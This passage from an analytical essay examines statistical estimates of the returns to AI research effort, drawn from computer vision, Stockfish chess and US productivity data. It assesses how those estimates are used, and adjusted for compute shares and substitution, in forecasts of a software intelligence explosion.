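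A lambda of 1.41 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.7 times as fast. That is hard to believe, because the stepping-on-toes effect should keep lambda below 1. Ho and Whitfill, who later used the same method, call such values unrealistic. They attribute the problem partly to a lack of data and hope that the ratio of the two parameters is still reasonably accurate.

The high lambda is mostly a product of the priors. Suppose that the data fixed r at exactly 1.45 and contained no other information. The half-Cauchy priors would then determine how to divide that ratio between lambda and beta, and the result would look much like the published one:

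| Parameter | Prior alone | Prior with r fixed at 1.45 | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda | 1 (0.08 to 12.7) | 1.20 (0.27 to 5.3) | 1.41 (0.29 to 6.0) |
| Beta | 1 (0.08 to 12.7) | 0.83 (0.19 to 3.7) | 0.99 (0.22 to 4.1) |

The parentheses contain 90% intervals. Both parameters start with a median of 1, so a ratio above 1 pushes lambda up and beta down. The published medians are somewhat higher than this simple calculation predicts, but the intervals are very similar. The estimate of 1.41 is therefore not evidence that vision researchers become more productive when there are more of them.

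If both series grew exponentially, their logarithms would be perfectly correlated, and more frequent measurements would not help separate lambda from beta. For less extreme cases, Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb. If the correlation between the two logarithms is ρ, the effective number of observations for separating lambda from beta is the actual number multiplied by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.9 therefore reduces 100 observations to an effective 19.

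To separate lambda from beta, researchers need data from periods when effort and efficiency follow different paths. If effort suddenly doubled, for example, an immediate acceleration in progress would indicate lambda, and a later slowdown as efficiency rose would indicate beta. A single growth rate for the decade doesn't show these changes.

The problem also affects the estimate of r. If lambda is at most 1 and r is about 1.45, beta is at most about 0.7. At such low values of beta, r depends heavily on the starting speed. A prior that ruled out a lambda above 1 would therefore probably widen the interval for r.

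### What richer data show for computer chess

Computer chess has enough data to compare the ratio estimate with a full statistical fit. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that volunteers have updated frequently since 2013. They had 255 observations of its efficiency and measured effort by the number of tests its developers completed each day.

Stockfish's developers report its strength as an Elo rating, a score based on results against opponents. They also know how much the rating rises when the engine gets more computing time. Erdil and colleagues used this relationship to convert gains in strength into gains in efficiency. Under their conversion, a version rated 100 points higher is about twice as efficient.

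Efficiency grew by 55% per year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives a ratio estimate of 2.4. But when Erdil and colleagues fitted the noisy Jones model by maximum likelihood, they got an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the model is right, the ratio estimate was almost three times too high. It was also above the threshold of 1, while the fitted value is below it, though not significantly.

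For this fit, they used a version of the noise that allows sudden jumps, such as the large one Stockfish had in 2020, when its developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions. They also estimated lambda and beta separately, at 0.39 and 0.48, with standard errors below 0.1. They could do this because the number of tests rose and fell over the years and was much less correlated with efficiency than research effort is in the American economy.

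#### What went wrong with the ratio

The ratio estimate needs either steady growth or continuously rising effort with a large lambda. Stockfish met neither condition, because effort fluctuated and lambda was low.

The low lambda probably accounts for much of the error. With an r of 0.83 and effort growing by 23% per year, efficiency would eventually grow by only about 19% per year, a third of the observed rate. But growth would approach that rate very slowly. The number of tests doubled about every three years, so even when growth was close to the steady rate, the remaining gap would take almost eight years to halve, and the whole data set covers only about a decade. On this reading, Stockfish improved quickly because many improvements were still easy to find, which made the ratio estimate of the returns to additional testing too high.

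The ratio isn't always so far off. For the American economy, maximum likelihood gives an r of 0.25, close to the ratio estimate of 0.27. That series covers 66 years, which gives growth much more time to settle.

#### Whether vision has the same problem

Vision should be less vulnerable than chess because its measured effort grew much faster. If lambda were as low as in chess, the gap between actual and steady growth would halve about every 33 months, so it would halve between three and four times over the decade.

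According to the simple solution of the model, if the true r were 1 instead of 1.45, efficiency would have doubled every four months in 2012 and slowed to a doubling every 12 months by 2022, assuming the chess value of lambda. That is fast but conceivable, and Erdil and Besiroglu had too few early models to rule it out. With a lambda of 1, efficiency would have doubled about every three weeks at the start, which is hardly plausible.

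A threefold overestimate like the one in chess is very unlikely. Even with the chess value of lambda, efficiency would have had to double in about six days in 2012 for r to be as low as 0.5.

There is some evidence of a mild slowdown in vision. In Hernandez and Brown's records, efficiency doubled every 13 months until September 2014 and every 17 months after that. Because these records contain few models, the timing of one successful design could explain the difference.

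The chess comparison therefore supports lowering the vision estimate modestly if lambda is low, but it doesn't justify dividing the estimate by three. The error could also go the other way, because a slow start would make the ratio too low.

### Testing whether effort affects progress at all

All these estimates assume that more research effort leads to faster progress. This is sensible for research in general, but a particular measure of effort might be almost unrelated to the gains it is supposed to explain. In the Jones model, that would mean a lambda of zero.

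Erdil and colleagues tested this for chess by comparing the full model with one that fixes lambda at zero. The full model fitted the data significantly better (p = 0.004), meaning that if the number of tests had no effect, an improvement at least this large would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time.

They also fitted both models to the first 80% of the observations and checked how well each predicted the rest. They chose the 80% cut-off so that the models could learn from the jump in 2020. The full model assigned the later data about 16 times as much probability as the other model did, which they describe as only a slight advantage.

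The same test found no statistically significant effect in the American productivity data (p = 0.13). Erdil and colleagues separately refitted the model to 100 simulated versions of the data, and lambda was negative in six of them. A negative lambda would mean that more research slows progress. These data alone provide only weak evidence that research affects productivity, partly because both series rose so smoothly, but they don't show that it has no effect.

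If lambda is positive in the American economy, then r is fairly well determined, with a standard error of about 0.06. But Erdil and colleagues argue that anyone who doubts this assumption has little reason to trust the estimate. The estimate depends on a causal link that the data do not establish.

Such a test is impossible for vision because there is only one observation. A model in which efficiency doubles every nine months, regardless of how many people work on it, would fit that observation perfectly. The published interval for lambda lies entirely above zero because the half-Cauchy prior allows only positive values, so it is not evidence of an effect.

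Even a significant result can be misleading if progress also affects effort, since researchers may join a field because it looks promising. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge this problem for chess and note that it could bias the estimated effect in either direction. Vision probably has the same problem, since AlexNet's success attracted many people to deep learning.

Economists often deal with this problem by finding something that changes effort but has no other influence on progress. A funding decision unrelated to a field's prospects might qualify. Erdil and colleagues found no suitable variable for chess.

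### A second estimate from paper counts

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill repeated the Bayesian analysis, measuring effort by the number of papers instead of the number of authors. They again used broad priors under which exponential growth is the typical outcome, and updated on a single rate of progress. Their central estimate of r is above 1 for vision and reinforcement learning, and higher still for language models, which the earlier analysis did not include.

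They emphasise that the uncertainty is very large and that their estimates range from below 1 to above 1. The two vision results are similar, but this is only weak confirmation because both analyses use the same model, database and subject tags.

Ho and Whitfill also point out that their analysis assumes a constant rate of software progress, for which they consider the evidence quite weak. They conclude that experiments would be more useful than further statistical work on existing data, which they think would add little. One proposed experiment would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how much progress each group makes. Random assignment would keep the most promising projects from systematically receiving the most resources. It would also create differences in effort unrelated to how far a field has already advanced, which the historical data for vision lack.

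## From the vision exponent to claims about self-accelerating AI progress

The vision estimate is now used as evidence in a debate about whether AI progress would keep accelerating if AI systems did the research. Eth and Davidson rely on it in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which the research organisation Forethought published in March 2025. They use "software intelligence explosion" to mean the case where r is above 1, so that progress accelerates once AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware.

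Their first reason for thinking that r exceeds 1 is the median vision estimate, which they round to 1.4. They note that the estimate's interval extends below 1, and that it would be wider if the number of authors were a poor measure of effort. They also warn that the estimate is for training efficiency, while their model concerns the efficiency of running AI systems.

Eth and Davidson add rougher evidence from algorithms in general. For large problems, the median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient per year over several decades, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% per year. That suggests an r of around 4, though they distrust the assumptions behind it. They also think the vision figure understates r because it omits new capabilities and improvements that developers make after the main training run, each of which might double r.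 Their best guess is therefore 1 to 4. Allowing for fixed hardware lowers it to between 0.5 and 2, and they conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely".

### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden (2025) use the vision figure more directly, for a simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They consider it the best available data on r and adjust it five times.

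| Reason for the adjustment | Change | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Vision estimate | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to exploit | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI automates research | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

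The factors of 1.45 and 0.75 are judgements with no supporting calculation. The factor of 9/16 replaces the nine-month efficiency doubling time with OpenAI's 16 months. Davidson and Houlden reason that growing hardware let researchers find easy improvements at each new scale, which would not happen on fixed hardware. OpenAI measured progress towards a fixed accuracy, so its figure should mostly exclude those improvements. But the amount of hardware needed to reach that accuracy fell over time, so Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that progress on fixed hardware might be slightly faster.

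In the last step, they assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. They put those limits about ten orders of magnitude away and expect software to cover three of them by 2030, which reduces r by three-tenths. Elsewhere in the paper, their median estimate of the distance to those limits is 11 orders of magnitude after automation, or 14 from today. Using 14 instead of ten would leave r at about 1.3.

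The upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. Together they multiply the vision estimate by about 0.86, so the result is above 1 only if the original estimate is above about 1.17. Applying them to Erdil and colleagues' 90% interval gives a range of 0.7 to 2.1. Starting from the lower vision estimate of 0.82 would be a mistake because the adjustments already include the 16-month doubling time.

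Davidson and Houlden use a wider range, from 0.4 to 3.6, and spread the probability evenly across it on a log scale. That puts 58% of the probability above 1, consistent with their estimate of about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate. The percentage therefore depends on both the median and the width of the range they chose.

Even an r of 1.2 would produce little acceleration in their simulation. With median values for the other parameters, r would drop below 1 after about seven further doublings of software, when progress would be only about 15% faster than at the start. Much more of the speed comes from their separate assumption that full automation immediately makes software progress about eight times as fast. They put the probability that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year at about 60%, and the probability of more than ten years at about 20%. The value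 of r matters most for the second outcome, which requires progress to keep accelerating for a long time.

### If experiments need compute

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose that s is the compute share, and that research effort equals L^(1−s) × E^s, where L is the number of researchers and E is the compute for experiments. If AI systems do the research on fixed hardware, L grows in proportion to efficiency A while E stays constant. The Jones model then gives

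growth rate of A = constant × A^(lambda × (1 − s) − beta)

The growth rate rises with A only if lambda × (1 − s) is greater than beta. Dividing by beta turns this into a new condition:

(1 − s) × r > 1

Ho and Whitfill apply this correction with a compute share of two-thirds, from their analysis of OpenAI's budget. This divides every estimate of r by three, so the vision figure falls from 1.44 to 0.48. With that share, r before the correction would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. An r of 1.44 would be enough only if the compute share were below 31%.

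#### Which compute share to use

A compute share of two-thirds is too high for past vision research, where Besiroglu and colleagues found shares of 29% to 44%. With a share of 36%, the corrected figure is 0.92. The share in vision research is the right one for estimating r from the history of vision, but predicting what automated researchers would achieve requires the share in the research they would do. If that research resembles today's work at OpenAI, two-thirds is the better value for the prediction.

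#### What the author count leaves out

The estimate of 1.44 also needs correcting because it counts only authors, and so attributes to people any gains that came from growth in computing power. Multiplying 1.44 by (1 − s) is right only if computing power grew exactly as fast as the number of authors.

The table first shows r recalculated with both inputs, with compute given a 36% share. It then shows the results of applying the condition for fixed hardware with each of the two shares. All rows use the nine-month efficiency doubling time, and the growth rates of compute are illustrative.

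| Growth of compute in vision, 2012–2022 | r with both inputs | (1 − s) × r, share of 36% | (1 − s) × r, share of two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 1.44 | 0.75 |
| Same as authors | 1.44 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Doubling every ten months | 1.3 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Doubling every six months | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.34 |

With the 36% share, the result exceeds 1 only if compute in vision research took longer than 16 or 17 months to double. With a share of two-thirds, the result stays below 1 even if compute did not grow. If compute in vision research doubled every six to ten months, as it did for prominent AI systems, the vision data do not support acceleration on fixed hardware unless something else raises r.

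Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter for this reason, although their model gives labour and compute equal weight. If compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers, equal weights would halve r, and their final value would be about 0.8 instead of 1.2. A reduction of a quarter implies that useful experimental compute grew only a third as fast as the number of researchers. They argue that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs grew along with the hardware, so researchers could not do more such experiments than before. They add that compute is less of a constraint on improvements made after training.

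#### Cheaper experiments

Better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same hardware. If a model takes half the computation to train, they can run twice as many experiments of that kind. Eth and Davidson argue that this could keep progress going on fixed hardware. Small experiments may also teach researchers enough to continue making progress. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation.

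In the model above, however, this argument doesn't make acceleration more likely. If better software multiplies the number of experiments in the future, it must have done so in the past too. Past effort then grew faster than hardware and author counts suggest, which lowers the estimate of r. If the compute share is the same in both periods, the lower estimate exactly offsets the benefit of the extra experiments, and the condition for acceleration is unchanged. The argument strengthens the case for acceleration if a lack of experiments would otherwise strictly limit the pace of research.

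### Whether labour can replace compute

The condition (1 − s) × r > 1 assumes that adding researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however little compute each of them has. If labour and compute are harder to exchange, extra researchers eventually contribute almost nothing. Economists often describe such cases with the following equation:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research, K is compute, L is labour, α is a weight, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 0, the equation reduces to the constant-share model above. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour increases, and Y approaches a ceiling. With equal weights and today's inputs set to 1, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ) times today's pace. It is about six times today's pace if ρ is −0.4 and 32 times if ρ is −0.2.

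Epoch used this model to argue that limited compute could soon stop a software intelligence explosion. It cited a study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval (2014) that implies a ρ of about −0.4, and claimed that at this value acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. If the pace of research has a fixed ceiling, even a very high r cannot sustain acceleration indefinitely, because further progress keeps getting harder.

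In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson responds to Epoch by pointing out that economists typically estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. Automated research could raise that ratio by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the equation over such a range. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever they have in abundance. Reorganising may take firms years, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks.

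He also argues that manufacturing data show the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median estimate was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. His other main argument is that the implied ceilings are implausibly low. A ρ of −0.4 would mean that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make AI software improve only six times as fast as it does today.

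The extreme case also suggests that thought can partly substitute for experiments. Davidson credits the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the example of AI systems that work through a neural network's calculations by reasoning, without running the network. Davidson accepts that this is impractical. The example is also poor evidence about substitution when hardware is fixed, because the AI systems need computing power to think and would probably use far more of it than the experiment would.

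Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Within that range, compute would matter little until AI had expanded research labour roughly 100,000-fold. He defines a software intelligence explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware, and puts the chance of one at 10% to 40%.

The manufacturing estimate is weak evidence about AI research, for the reasons Davidson gives. But his own range relies heavily on judgements about how fast research could possibly go. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the relationship directly from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute at AI companies, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls their findings inconclusive. Like Ho and Whitfill, it proposes randomised experiments. As a cheaper option, it also suggests asking managers how much faster they would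 progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### More copies or better models

The vision estimate is about the efficiency of training models. Only improvements in the efficiency of running models directly increase the number of AI systems doing research on fixed hardware, and the two kinds of efficiency may improve at different rates.

Davidson and Houlden compare training efficiency with running efficiency using DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, which found that developers make the best use of a computing budget by scaling model size and training data in equal proportion. Suppose a new method achieves the same performance with a model half the size. Running the model takes half the computation, and training it takes a quarter, because the model is half as large and needs half as much data. A fourfold gain in training efficiency would therefore give only a twofold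 gain in running efficiency, and r would fall by half. Other improvements help training and running equally. Davidson and Houlden settle on an r of about 1 for this step.

They then raise it to between 1 and 2 because developers can also make finished models cheaper to run, for example by training a small model to imitate a large one, storing parameters with less precision, or reusing earlier calculations. This range is a useful check on their main estimate because it does not require putting a value on greater intelligence. But it does not include the reduction for fixed experimental compute.

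The vision data offer a more direct comparison. Using the author count, Hernandez and Brown's two doubling times for running models, 15 and 13 months, give r values of 0.87 and 1.0. Thompson and colleagues' estimate for a single pass through the network gives 1.2. Running efficiency in vision therefore improved more than half as fast as training efficiency, but r is close to 1 even before any correction for compute.

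#### The value of greater capability

Developers can also use more efficient training to build a better model on the same hardware. Davidson and Houlden estimate that one doubling of training efficiency, used this way, is worth about two doublings of the AI workforce. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5.

This factor of two could reverse the conclusion about fixed hardware. If compute doubled every six to ten months, it would raise the corrected figures from 0.65–0.83 to 1.3–1.7 with the vision compute share. With OpenAI's share of two-thirds, the figures would reach only 0.7–0.9. The importance of capability therefore has to be judged together with the importance of compute.

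The factor is hard to verify. Davidson and Houlden cite a guess by Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The extra copies and speed are equivalent to about 12 doublings of the workforce. A million-fold increase is about 20 doublings of effective compute, so a factor of two would require 40 doublings of the workforce. Greater capability would have to account for the other 28, making each copy as useful as about 250 million less capable ones. That is conceivable if some discoveries are beyond any number of weaker researchers, but we can infer little about gaps of that size from differences in productivity between people.

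Ho and Whitfill note that accounting for intelligence could change r in either direction. Smarter researchers may be worth far more than additional ones, but past progress may have been much slower if measured by intelligence instead of efficiency.

#### Time for retraining

Better training methods help only once developers have trained a new model, which can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each gain to shorten training. If efficiency improved thirtyfold, they could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model.

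Davidson and Houlden add this to their simulation by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after five doublings of software, it now doubles after six. Acceleration is slower, but the threshold for r stays the same, and their main results hardly change.

### From vision to language models

The AI systems that might automate research are more likely to resemble language models than the image classifiers of 2012 to 2022, but vision has better public data. Researchers can look up a vision model's accuracy and estimate the computation used to train it, whereas estimates for leading language models often require guesses about a company's staff and training costs.

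In 2023, Davidson halved his vision estimate because he expected slower progress towards advanced AI than in image recognition. In 2025, he and Houlden applied no such discount. They mentioned preliminary work by Epoch suggesting that r is somewhat higher for language models, but made no upward adjustment because the evidence was speculative.

Published estimates for language models do not settle whether r is higher, since Ho and Whitfill's paper counts put it above the vision value and their OpenAI data put it at about 0.96. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a value of 1, because it takes both training efficiency and research effort to have tripled each year. It also lists other estimates of efficiency growth, which would give very different results if effort still tripled:

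| What the efficiency estimate covers | Improvement per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 |
| Main training run, leading models | 2.5 times | 0.83 |
| Main training run, general estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, highest estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Research effort here includes both labour and compute, so the closest equivalents for vision are the combined estimates of 1.0 to 1.3, not the author-based 1.44. The central values are similar, but this only weakly supports transferring the vision result, because both depend on uncertain efficiency estimates and assumed compute shares.

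The difference between small and leading models raises another problem for progress on fixed hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only while there is enough training compute to use them. Once compute becomes the limit, automated researchers could keep inventing better algorithms without making their models more capable. More optimistically, the paper suggests that the difference may exist because researchers expected hardware to keep growing and so developed methods that work best at large scale. They might look for different methods if that growth stopped.

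### Measuring the feedback in 2026

A high r is not enough to accelerate progress if more efficient training adds little to the research AI systems can do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore estimates the whole feedback loop from efficiency to capability to research effort. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Doubling training efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. With r at 1, progress accelerates only if those 4.5 points more than double research effort, which requires an increase of about 15% per point.

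The paper compares this threshold with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude models made them four times as productive. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If productivity quadrupled over that rise, each point increased it by about 9%, which is below the threshold. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so the true increase per point may be smaller.

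Using the vision exponent would not reverse this conclusion. At about 9% per point, doubling efficiency raises research effort by roughly 48%, or 0.56 doublings. With an r of 1.44, that extra effort produces 0.81 further doublings of efficiency, so the feedback still weakens with each round. Sustaining it would require an r of about 1.8. The author-based estimate of 1.44 is also too high for this calculation, which requires a return to labour and compute combined.

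This result doesn't contradict Eth and Davidson, who ask what would happen after AI systems had taken over all AI research. The 2026 analysis covers a period in which people still did much of the work. It predicts that the effect of capability on research will grow, and it does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. It cites OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute running internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

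Automation may also speed up only some parts of research. Suppose that training has two equally expensive processes, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced its cost to zero, total efficiency would only double. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that such limits will cause temporary growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the process that AI systems can't improve holds it back. A single exponent for all of vision cannot reveal these limits, because human researchers could work on every part of the problem.

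The value of r for a whole field can also differ from its value for one company. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that organisations that share their improvements can have self-amplifying progress collectively even when none of them would have it alone. The vision estimate comes from a field whose researchers widely shared papers and code, so it is a better guide to AI research as a whole than to a single company that automates its research and keeps the results secret.
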